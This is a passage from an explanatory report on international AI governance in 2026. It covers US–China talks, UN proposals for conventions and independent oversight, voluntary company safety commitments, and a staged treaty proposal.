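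Competition continues alongside the talks. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". In September, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government restricted China's access to rented chips.

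Almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, according to Regroup Playbook. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Singapore proposed a framework convention, which would set general principles and leave the details for later. Germany and Singapore wanted compulsory testing and incident reports, while Britain suggested global principles. More than 30 countries joined a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should remain under human direction and governments should consider whether a new institution is needed.

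That debate drew on both nuclear and biological precedents. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) appeared the week before the leaders met. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, drew on the governance of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on AI's dangers on 23 September.

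The UN has set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue open to every country, but neither carries out inspections. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to create a framework with independent oversight for managing AI's risks by the following year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The UN's large membership would give such a framework legitimacy, but Lewis thinks talks should begin elsewhere because the membership is so large.

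Leading developers have also made voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it does not cover the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models.

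Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their treaty, since they do not expect governments to adopt it in one step. It begins with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent, and adds limits later. The incident channel and the sharing of test methods would fit into the first stage. Outside auditors could also contribute if the companies let them share their findings with other governments.
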